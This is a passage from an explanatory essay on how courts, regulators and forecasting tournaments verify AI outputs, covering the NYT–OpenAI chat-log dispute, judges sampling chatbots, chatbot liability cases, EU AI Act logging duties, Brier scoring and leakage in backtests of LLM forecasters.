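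The number of attempts the Times made matters much more if the question is how often ChatGPT gives people articles they would otherwise pay for. American courts consider harm to the market for the original work when they decide whether copying is fair use, meaning lawful without permission. But even the total would be hard to interpret without knowing how the Times had spread its attempts.

| How the Times might have used 30,000 attempts | What 100 successes would suggest |
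|---|---|
| One try on each of 30,000 articles | A single try retrieves about one article in 300 |
| 300 tries on each of 100 articles, with one success each | All 100 articles are retrievable, but each takes about 300 tries |
| 29,900 tries to find a good prompt, then one try on each of 100 articles | Anyone who knows the prompt can retrieve such articles easily |

OpenAI runs the servers, so it could presumably have worked out which of these was closest, but its brief gave only the rough total. None of them would show what ordinary readers receive, since few people try to extract old articles.

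In *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024), The New York Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had needed to do so because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. This is a good answer on memorisation but a weaker one on frequency, because the Times didn't say how many attempts it had made. It did point to press reports of people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

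### The fight over the logs

OpenAI's own logs could show what ordinary users received. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected. Its duty to keep new conversations indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025.

The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the dispute then narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search this sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations suing it. In November 2025, Wang instead ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. District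 judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the plaintiffs would have seen the matches but couldn't have checked what the search had missed. The Times's 100 examples had the same defect. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang considered the logs relevant partly because OpenAI had accused the Times of manipulating evidence. OpenAI had argued that the Times's examples were not typical, which made typical conversations relevant too.

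In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one copy per 830,000 conversations. At the same rate, 1.4 billion conversations would contain about 1,700 copies. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

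The 24 copies and the 100 examples are compatible. The first figure estimates how often copying happened in ordinary use, while the examples show what GPT-4 could reproduce when someone tried to make it copy. The sample also excluded customers who use OpenAI's developer interface, which is how the Times obtained its examples. The count of verbatim copies leaves out close paraphrases, and a filter that OpenAI introduced to block copied text may have lowered the rate. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter.

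Each side has also accused the other of destroying records. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence* reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". OpenAI says the Times secretly deleted evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

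As of early November 2026, the court had not ruled on either side's request for summary judgment, which could settle the fair use question without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). So no judge had decided how much weight the 100 examples or the 24 copies deserve.

### A judge's thirty answers

Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court in Atlanta, has tried a more open way of using repeated outputs, in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon robbed a shop by pointing a gun at a cashier, but he didn't touch the cashier as far as the record shows. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Judge Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court, applied the increase because the court's earlier decisions required it, though all three judges thought those decisions were wrong.

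Newsom had suggested in an earlier case that chatbots might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. Colorado Lawyer (2026) recounts that Newsom looked up "landscaping" in several dictionaries, found no single controlling definition, and had a clerk ask ChatGPT. In Deleon's case, Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained".

Newsom asked ChatGPT and then Claude: "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" When Newsom asked Claude again, the answer was slightly different, and Newsom began to worry that the model's answers did not accurately reflect how people use the phrase. So Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini the same question ten times each, each time in a new chat, and attached all 30 answers to the *Deleon* concurrence.

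The answers varied in length, structure and choice of examples but agreed that physical restraint involves physical means. ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, means or barriers in every answer. Gemini didn't always use those terms, but its examples involved touch or a physical object, such as holding someone, tying them up or locking them up. A law clerk also asked an OpenAI model at temperature zero, and its answer distinguished physical measures from "verbal commands or psychological tactics". This supported Newsom's view that pointing a gun is not physical restraint.

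Newsom argued that the variation was a reason for more confidence. If someone could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase meant, the answers would differ in detail but share a common core, and that core would be the ordinary meaning. Newsom proposed using models only alongside dictionaries and other established methods.

Publishing all 30 answers guards against selective reporting far better than quoting one would have. But ten answers from one model are still a small sample. A model that gave a different definition 26% of the time would still produce ten matching answers in a row about 5% of the time.

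The comparison with a survey is less convincing. Ten people have each learned and used English separately, whereas ten samples come from one model trained on one set of data. Lowering the temperature would also make the answers more alike without changing how anyone speaks, so the spread of answers can't measure how much ordinary speakers disagree. Three models provide some independent evidence, but their training text overlaps.

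Legal scholars and linguists have criticised the practice more broadly. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues caution lawyers and judges against accepting chatbots' interpretations of a text without checking them. One difficulty is that developers train chatbots further to give answers people find helpful, so the chatbots' definitions don't directly reflect how the public uses words. A better test would compare the models' answers with those of a representative group of people.

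The choice of question may matter more than the number of samples. Newsom asked for a definition and then applied it to the robbery. He noted that other researchers have described the facts to a model and asked whether the term covers them. A lawyer could try both kinds of question, collect ten genuine answers to each, and show the court only the favourable set. To prevent this, the parties could agree on the questions before anyone runs them, or the judge could report the results for several wordings.

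### Answering for a single statement

Someone who relies on a chatbot's answer usually has no reason to ask the same question 30 times. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and later applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

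In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held that the airline's chatbot was part of its website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal rejected what was in effect an argument by Air Canada that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling did not depend on whether a chatbot can assert anything. The link to the correct policy did not protect the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

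Moffatt had a screenshot, and Air Canada had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. If the airline had disputed the screenshot, its own logs would have been important, because a screenshot can omit earlier messages and other replies. The tribunal didn't need to know how often the chatbot gave this answer, because Moffatt had relied on a single reply. The number of attempts could matter in a similar case, because a customer who asked ten times, got the correct policy nine times and acted on the one wrong answer would struggle to show that doing so was reasonable.

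In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), repeated prompting helped OpenAI. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It accurately summarised passages that he pasted into the chat. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open links. He tried again, and it invented a summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it.

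Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for the company on several independent grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT contradict itself by summarizing a document it had just told him it couldn't read. The court also found that Walters had suffered no loss and had not proved that OpenAI was at fault.

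This case does not show that a disclaimer always protects a company. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl doubted the answer, checked it and kept it private. The court would have faced a harder case if Riehl had believed the summary and printed it. General warnings are also a weak safeguard because they accompany true and false answers alike, which doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Neither ruling binds other courts.

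### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

Moffatt used a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had written. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies themselves to keep records of certain systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help judges interpret the law.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

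Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 mentions discarded outputs. Suppose an employer regenerates an applicant's score until it is low enough to justify a rejection. There is a good argument that the logs should include the earlier scores because they are relevant to monitoring the system. But a provider could design its system to record only the final score and argue that this was enough. Without clearer guidance or a court ruling, an applicant can't count on learning how many scores the employer generated.

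The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face from security footage with a police database. Its minimum list covers:

- when each use started and ended
- which database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result

Suppose a police officer searches with ten edited versions of a photograph and only the last produces a match. If each search counts as a separate use, the log will record ten searches, but the system need not keep the nine photographs that failed. A defence lawyer could then find out how many searches the officer ran without being able to see those nine photographs.

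These duties were originally going to apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts, the amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028. Most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems, so the logging duties probably wouldn't have covered the one that misled Moffatt.

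### Complete logs and users' privacy

A rule requiring companies to keep every output would expose a lot of private information. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble. Most of the people whose conversations OpenAI had to preserve had nothing to do with the newspaper's lawsuit. Removing names and addresses helps, but the details in a conversation can still identify the person.

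According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang held that OpenAI had not shown how disclosure would endanger privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access. This is a reasonable defence of producing a limited sample under supervision, but a weaker defence of the earlier preservation order. That order overrode users' decisions to delete their conversations, and did so before anyone knew whether the conversations were relevant.

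Other people may also use stored logs in ways that users did not expect. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The claim is unproven, but the risk of unexpected use grows with the amount of text a company keeps.

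The case for complete logs is strongest when an organisation publishes an answer or uses one to make a decision about someone else. An employer that uses AI to score job applicants chooses which output to act on, and the applicants bear the consequences. The employer should have to keep every score it generates, and only the applicant, regulators and courts should have access. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash makes no public claim and has a much better reason to want the conversation deleted.

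For private chats, a company could delete the text when the user asks and keep only the time, the model version, and each reply's salted hash and place in the sequence of regenerations. A customer who had saved a reply and had the salt needed to recompute its hash could prove that the reply was genuine and show whether it was the first answer or the ninth, but nobody could read the deleted replies from the record. The record would also have to be tamper-evident, so that the company couldn't change it without being detected.

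Hashes would not have helped the Times, because searching for copied passages requires the text. A random sample exposes fewer people than a full archive, but it has to be large when the event is rare. At the rate OpenAI's expert reported, a sample of one million conversations would have had about a 30% chance of containing no copied article.

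## The Good Judgment Project and the scoring of human forecasters

In a lawsuit, people usually have to reconstruct what a chatbot wrote after the dispute has begun. The organisers of a forecasting tournament can avoid this by fixing the questions, deadlines and scoring rule in advance and recording every forecast as it arrives. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its human forecasters couldn't generate new forecasts as quickly as an AI system can, but the project still had to deal with vague claims, skipped questions, revised answers and lucky winners, which are also problems with AI systems.

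### Forecasts too vague to score

In the 1980s, Tetlock was struck by the deep disagreements among respected analysts about the Cold War (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). It was hard to tell who was right because experts rarely made claims that anyone could check.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the example of the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastwards could provoke a nationalist backlash in Russia. When researchers ask people what probability "could" or "might" means, the answers range from about 10% to about 85%. A columnist who writes "could" can therefore take credit if the event happens and avoid blame if it doesn't. Readers can't tell from Friedman's columns whether he is an excellent forecaster.

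Forecasters can make excuses even after a clear miss. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two common ones, that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Some experts who had expected the Soviet Union to survive argued that it would have if the 1991 coup plotters had been less drunk.

Tetlock responded by collecting predictions precise enough to check and waiting to see whether they came true. Between 1987 and 2003, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. Harford sums up the result as barely better than dart-throwing chimps. The experts were overconfident, and Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that simply extrapolating from past trends beat all of them.

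Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. The study therefore showed how experts did as a group, but no individual had to answer for a bad record. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the experts also had little incentive to do their best. When the project later invited well-known pundits to compete in public, more than 90% declined. A few were willing to compete anonymously, and some replied that they didn't make predictions.

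### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

American intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want a better measure of accuracy. Critics blamed them for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for overestimating the chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for its latest conspicuous mistake learns to avoid repeating it, which makes the opposite mistake more likely. A score averaged over many questions counts both kinds of mistake.

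The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for these agencies, invited five university-based teams to compete. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions. IARPA chose the questions, so teams couldn't pick subjects that suited them.

Each question had to pass what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer it without asking what it meant. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "Will there be a significant outbreak of H5N1 in China in 2012?" H5N1 is a strain of bird flu, and the question defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Forecasters entered a probability on the project's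 website and could change it until the question closed.

The project paid volunteers who answered at least 25 questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy. The only reward for accuracy was status, through leaderboards that showed the best scores.

Volunteers could choose which questions to answer, so they could look good by answering only easy ones. To discourage this, the project gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of the others in their experimental group. Skipping therefore made sense only for people who expected to do worse than average. When the researchers later compared individuals, they left out these filled-in scores and measured each forecast against other people's forecasts on the same question.

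### Why honesty gives the best expected score

IARPA used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster states p. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is:

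q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Forecasters don't know q, but the same algebra works with their own belief in its place. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

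Some natural-looking rules don't have this property. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting website Metaculus describes a rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the correct answer. This rule rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty.

Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecaster declares an event impossible and it happens, the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty. The Brier score for the same mistake is 1, which the forecaster can eventually offset with better forecasts.

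The proof also assumes that forecasters want the lowest expected score. A prize for first place can make gambling worthwhile, and a score that compares forecasters with one another is open to cheating. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the same questions. This improves the real account's relative score without making its forecasts more accurate.

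### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. But someone can be perfectly calibrated and useless. If half of all events on a list happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. (The word also means settling a question once the outcome is known.)

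To calculate both, a scorer groups forecasts by their stated probability. Group k contains n forecasts of probability f, and a share o of its events happen. Across all N forecasts, the share that happen is ō. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(f − o)² − (1/N) Σ n(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The sums run over the groups. The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third depends only on how often the events happen. The table applies the formula to three imaginary forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes".

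| Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% on 50, 20% on 50 | 40 and 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% on 50, 0% on 50 | 40 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who claims certainty tells the events apart as well as the one who says 80% and 20%, but scores worse because of overconfidence. A reader who knew about the overconfidence could remove the calibration error by replacing every 100% with 80% and every 0% with 20%. Nobody can improve the first forecaster's answers that way, because they are all the same.

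### Scoring every day

Forecasters often change their minds over the months that a question stays open, so the Good Judgment Project averaged their scores over days, with each forecast standing until its author changed it. If only the last forecast had counted, forecasters could have guessed carelessly at the start and corrected the number at the end, when the answer was almost obvious.

If someone forecasts 70% for five days and 90% for five more, and the event happens, the first five days score 0.09 each and the last five score 0.01 each, for an average of 0.05. Scoring only the final forecast would give 0.01. The forecaster still benefits from revising, since staying at 70% would have scored 0.09, but the early forecast still counts. If an operator silently regenerated an AI's forecast halfway through, the two forecasts would be scored the same way, provided the organiser had stored the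 earlier one.

Early accuracy deserves this weight because a warning is more useful when there is still time to act on it. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* includes timing in its definition of a good forecast. A forecaster can still avoid the difficult early days by answering late, but an organiser could discourage this by filling in the missing days with the group's average score.

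Daily averaging can also undermine the honesty proof. IARPA's questions closed as soon as the event happened, so an early event left fewer days to average. Suppose a ten-day question is about an event that has a 20% chance of happening at the end of day one and otherwise can't happen. The first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only a tenth of it if it doesn't. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is therefore about 71%, not 20%. Honesty becomes optimal again if the average covers all ten days and everyone gets a perfect score for the days after the event.

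### What made the forecasters more accurate

The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and with or without about 45 minutes of training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers called the 60 best performers (the top 2%) superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

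The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, on questions that stayed open at least a month. These scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so on a yes-or-no question they are twice as large as those above. A forecaster who always says 50% therefore scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
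| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters did about as well in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone did in the last week. Teamwork helped throughout. Training helped people who worked alone, but it helped people in teams less consistently.

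Picking the top 2% of a large group is a form of best-of-n, so some of the winners must have been lucky. The researchers checked for this by scoring the winners on new questions the following year. As a group, the winners did not fall back towards the average, as they would have if their first-year results had been mostly luck. Individual performance varied more, and Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

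That test doesn't isolate individual skill, because the winners now had excellent teammates and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. There was no comparison group of equally good forecasters outside the elite teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports cleaner evidence from an analysis that excluded the elite teams. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The gap between the two groups lasted through the remaining questions, over two years.

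Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, but much of their advantage came from resolution. Forecasters overall were generally well calibrated, though least so when they gave a probability of 100%. Those forecasts were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters' failure to update.

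A bad score on one question is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a lethal confrontation would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. This was sensible, since less time remained for a confrontation, but on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible score.

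For its official entries, the project used algorithms to combine its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best algorithms beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Because these figures describe the best of several algorithms, luck may have raised them a little. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year.

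A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, where they traded on the outcomes and the prices served as probabilities. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, the project put the margin at 25 or 30% and said that superforecasters beat its own market of volunteers by about as much. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that selecting elite forecasters mattered more than whether they used a market. A fair comparison would therefore have been between superforecasters and the best analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, have acknowledged that imprecise language on its website added to the confusion.

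### Judging forecasters on results or on reasoning

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. A tournament makes people answer for results, but many psychologists have preferred to judge people on how they reach a decision, because outcomes depend partly on luck and the pressure to get results can make people think less carefully.

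In the tournament's fourth season, from August 2014 to June 2015, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and other members of the project compared the two approaches. They gave 1,850 volunteers the same 90-minute training and randomly assigned them to three groups. They judged the first group on its Brier scores, the second on its process (its effort and reasoning), and the third on both, weighted equally.

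Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and including links to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the volunteers' written explanations without seeing their names or probabilities. The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast, on the 0-to-2 scale.

| What the researchers judged | Brier score | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
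|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Results and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group judged on results made the most accurate forecasts, and its lead over the process group grew during the season. Among individuals, the difference was small and appeared only on later questions. The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations, but when readers changed their forecasts, these explanations improved accuracy no more than the other groups' did.

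Unsurprisingly, people were most accurate when they were held accountable for accuracy. They also got feedback about three times a month, while the process group got a score once a month and didn't see its Brier scores until the season ended. A better process score might have narrowed the gap. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but it was not properly matched with the others, so its much worse result is weak evidence that accountability helps.

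Tournaments also suit this kind of learning because they supply many questions with clear answers. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), Chang's dissertation, found that accountability helped only under certain conditions and sometimes made judgements worse on politically charged or highly unpredictable tasks. Tetlock warned in an interview with Beck (2017) that people who must answer to an audience sometimes just conform to its views.

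### How a score can influence an AI system

Leaderboards motivated the project's volunteers because people care about their standing. A language model has no such concern, but its Brier score can still change its behavior by influencing the people who build, buy or train it.

Developers can use scores to find where a model is overconfident, then adjust its probabilities. Buyers can refuse to pay for a system with a poor record, but they need to know that the record belongs to the system on sale. An AI company can replace the model behind a product, whereas a volunteer who returned for another season was still the same person. The project's questions stayed open for more than three months on average, so a company could replace its model before anyone could score the forecasts.

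Developers can use the score directly as a reward when training a model. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* likewise treats the score in human tournaments as a reward, which forecasters pursue even where it departs from what the organisers want. Training on the rule that Metaculus considers, which rewards exaggeration, would push a model's forecasts towards 0% and 100%. The Brier score avoids this, but a system that could influence events might still improve its score by making its forecasts come true.

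Scoring limits what an operator can gain from resampling, because nobody can tell before the outcome is known which of 50 sampled probabilities will score best. Suppose a model usually outputs 60%, and the true probability is 60%. An operator who instead picks a sample of 95%, because it makes a better headline, worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.36 (lower is better). The operator can gain only by waiting for the outcome before choosing, or by entering several forecasts under different names.

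Averaging the samples is a better use of them. If half of a model's samples are 50% and half are 90%, and the event happens, the samples score 0.13 on average, while their mean of 70% scores 0.09. The gap of 0.04 is the variance of the samples, and it is the same if the event doesn't happen.

The project's best algorithm averaged the forecasts and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Tetlock explains why with the example of advisers who each tell a president that something is 75% likely. The combined evidence justifies more than 75% if one adviser relies on satellite pictures, another on intercepted messages and another on spies, but only 75% if they all know the same things. Repeated samples from one model, like Judge Newsom's ten answers from each chatbot, are much closer to advisers who all know the same things.

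Judging AI systems by their explanations looks less promising than judging people by theirs. Harford writes that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification", and an operator can resample a model until it produces a persuasive explanation. It also takes almost no effort to have a model produce the links and frequent updates that raised a volunteer's process score.

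### Questions that scores don't reach

A forecaster's score is informative only after many questions have been settled, and IARPA chose questions that would make this possible. Kokotajlo notes that the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. The results are therefore weak evidence about who can forecast rare or distant events.

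Rare events are hard to score even when the questions are clear. A forecaster who puts the risk of a disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. The difference becomes obvious only if the disaster happens, and it might take a hundred similar questions before one does.

A deadline can give the wrong impression of a forecast about distant events. In 1992, one of the experts in Tetlock's early study predicted a war between Russia and Ukraine by 1997, with Russia particularly interested in Crimea and some of Ukraine's eastern provinces. Much of this happened in 2014. The expert got a terrible score for a forecast that Tetlock says nobody can "sweep under the rug". But giving credit for it would again let forecasters excuse a miss by saying the event will happen eventually, which deadlines exist to prevent.

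Many policy questions are about what would happen if a government chose one course or another. Forecasters in a tournament can give a probability under each policy, but the organizers can score only the forecast for the policy that the government adopts. There is no outcome to compare with the other forecast, however important it was to the decision.

Scores also don't measure how good someone is at thinking of questions. Before the invasion of Iraq, Friedman asked whether Iraq was the way it was because of Saddam Hussein, or Saddam Hussein was the way he was because of Iraq. Tetlock calls this a brilliant question, although even a clairvoyant couldn't answer it with a yes or no. He would like writers such as Friedman to help tournaments decide what to ask.

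## Forecasting tournaments for AI systems

The Good Judgment Project took four years to score its forecasters because it had to wait for events to happen. An AI developer can get a score in an afternoon by running a backtest, in which a system forecasts past events while the developer tries to keep the outcomes hidden from it. Backtests are useful for comparing designs quickly, but they are weaker evidence of skill than forecasts of future events, because the outcomes may leak to the system and the developer already knows them.

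A developer who knows the answers can try 50 prompts and report the one that scores best. If the 50 are equally good and their Brier scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best will look about 0.011 better than it is. When a system has to answer before the event, nobody can look up the outcome or use it to choose a prompt.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a system can learn about events it is supposed to be predicting. Many systems search the web, and developers restrict the search to pages published before a chosen date. This restriction can fail because websites often update a page without changing its date. When the researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to January to September 2024, one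 result dated 14 January highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

Search engines can also leak information about later events through their choice of old pages. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page is old, the selection gives a system a hint about what will matter later.

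The choice of questions can give away answers too. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a developer uses the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is "no". Similarly, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can close early only with a "yes". A system that knows roughly when the test takes place can infer both answers without knowing anything about the Queen or Sudan.

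Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had closed early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Even these small shares can matter, because the gaps between good forecasters are also small. If leaks let a system answer 3.8% of questions perfectly, and it would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.15 on them, its average score improves by about 0.006.

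The problem is worse when developers write questions from news reports after the events. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

A model may also have information from after its official knowledge cutoff. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They concede that this could have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

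Copying human forecasts is a problem even when the outcome is still unknown. Many test questions come from prediction markets, so a system can find the market's probability and repeat it, matching the crowd without showing any judgement of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving systems the market price openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

They argue that a reader usually can't rule out that leaks raised a published score, which is reason enough to prefer a test on future events. They don't prove that leaks raised any particular score.

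### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In September 2024, Phan, Khoja and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, announced a system that searched the news and used GPT-4o to produce probabilities. They titled their report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* and supported the claim with a backtest on 177 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The system's Brier score was 0.0934, and the site's human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better).

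The crowd is hard to beat because combined forecasts are usually more accurate than those of most of their contributors. But the system's lead was only 0.0018, and it depended on Platt scaling, which uses past results to make a forecaster's probabilities more or less extreme. Before this adjustment, the system scored 0.0999 and was behind the crowd. The researchers did not adjust the crowd's forecasts in the same way.

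Danny Halawi, whose dataset is the one with 3.8% leaky questions, reported that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. Halawi also objected that GPT-4o's knowledge might extend past the cutoff the researchers relied on.

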